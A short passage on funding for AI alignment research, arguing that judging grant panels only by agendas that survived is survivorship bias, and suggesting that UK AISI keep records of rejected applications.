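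None of these three agendas seems to have received its first money from a panel that scored proposals under an open call. All three survived, so they are too biased a sample to show that such panels cannot start unorthodox agendas. Boudreau and colleagues cite an earlier study in which, among natural scientists whose first application for a project failed, 33 to 48 per cent abandoned that line of research. Alignment agendas that ended this way are hard to find, because a rejected proposal may be the only record of them.

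Suppose individual donors start 50 agendas and committees start 10, and two from each group survive. Someone who looked only at the four survivors would think donors and committees were equally good at choosing, although the committees' choices survived five times as often. An agenda may also survive because its founders are famous, persistent or rich. For a fair comparison, researchers would need a record of every agenda that sought a first grant, including the failures. UK AISI could start such a record with the roughly 740 applications it turned down.
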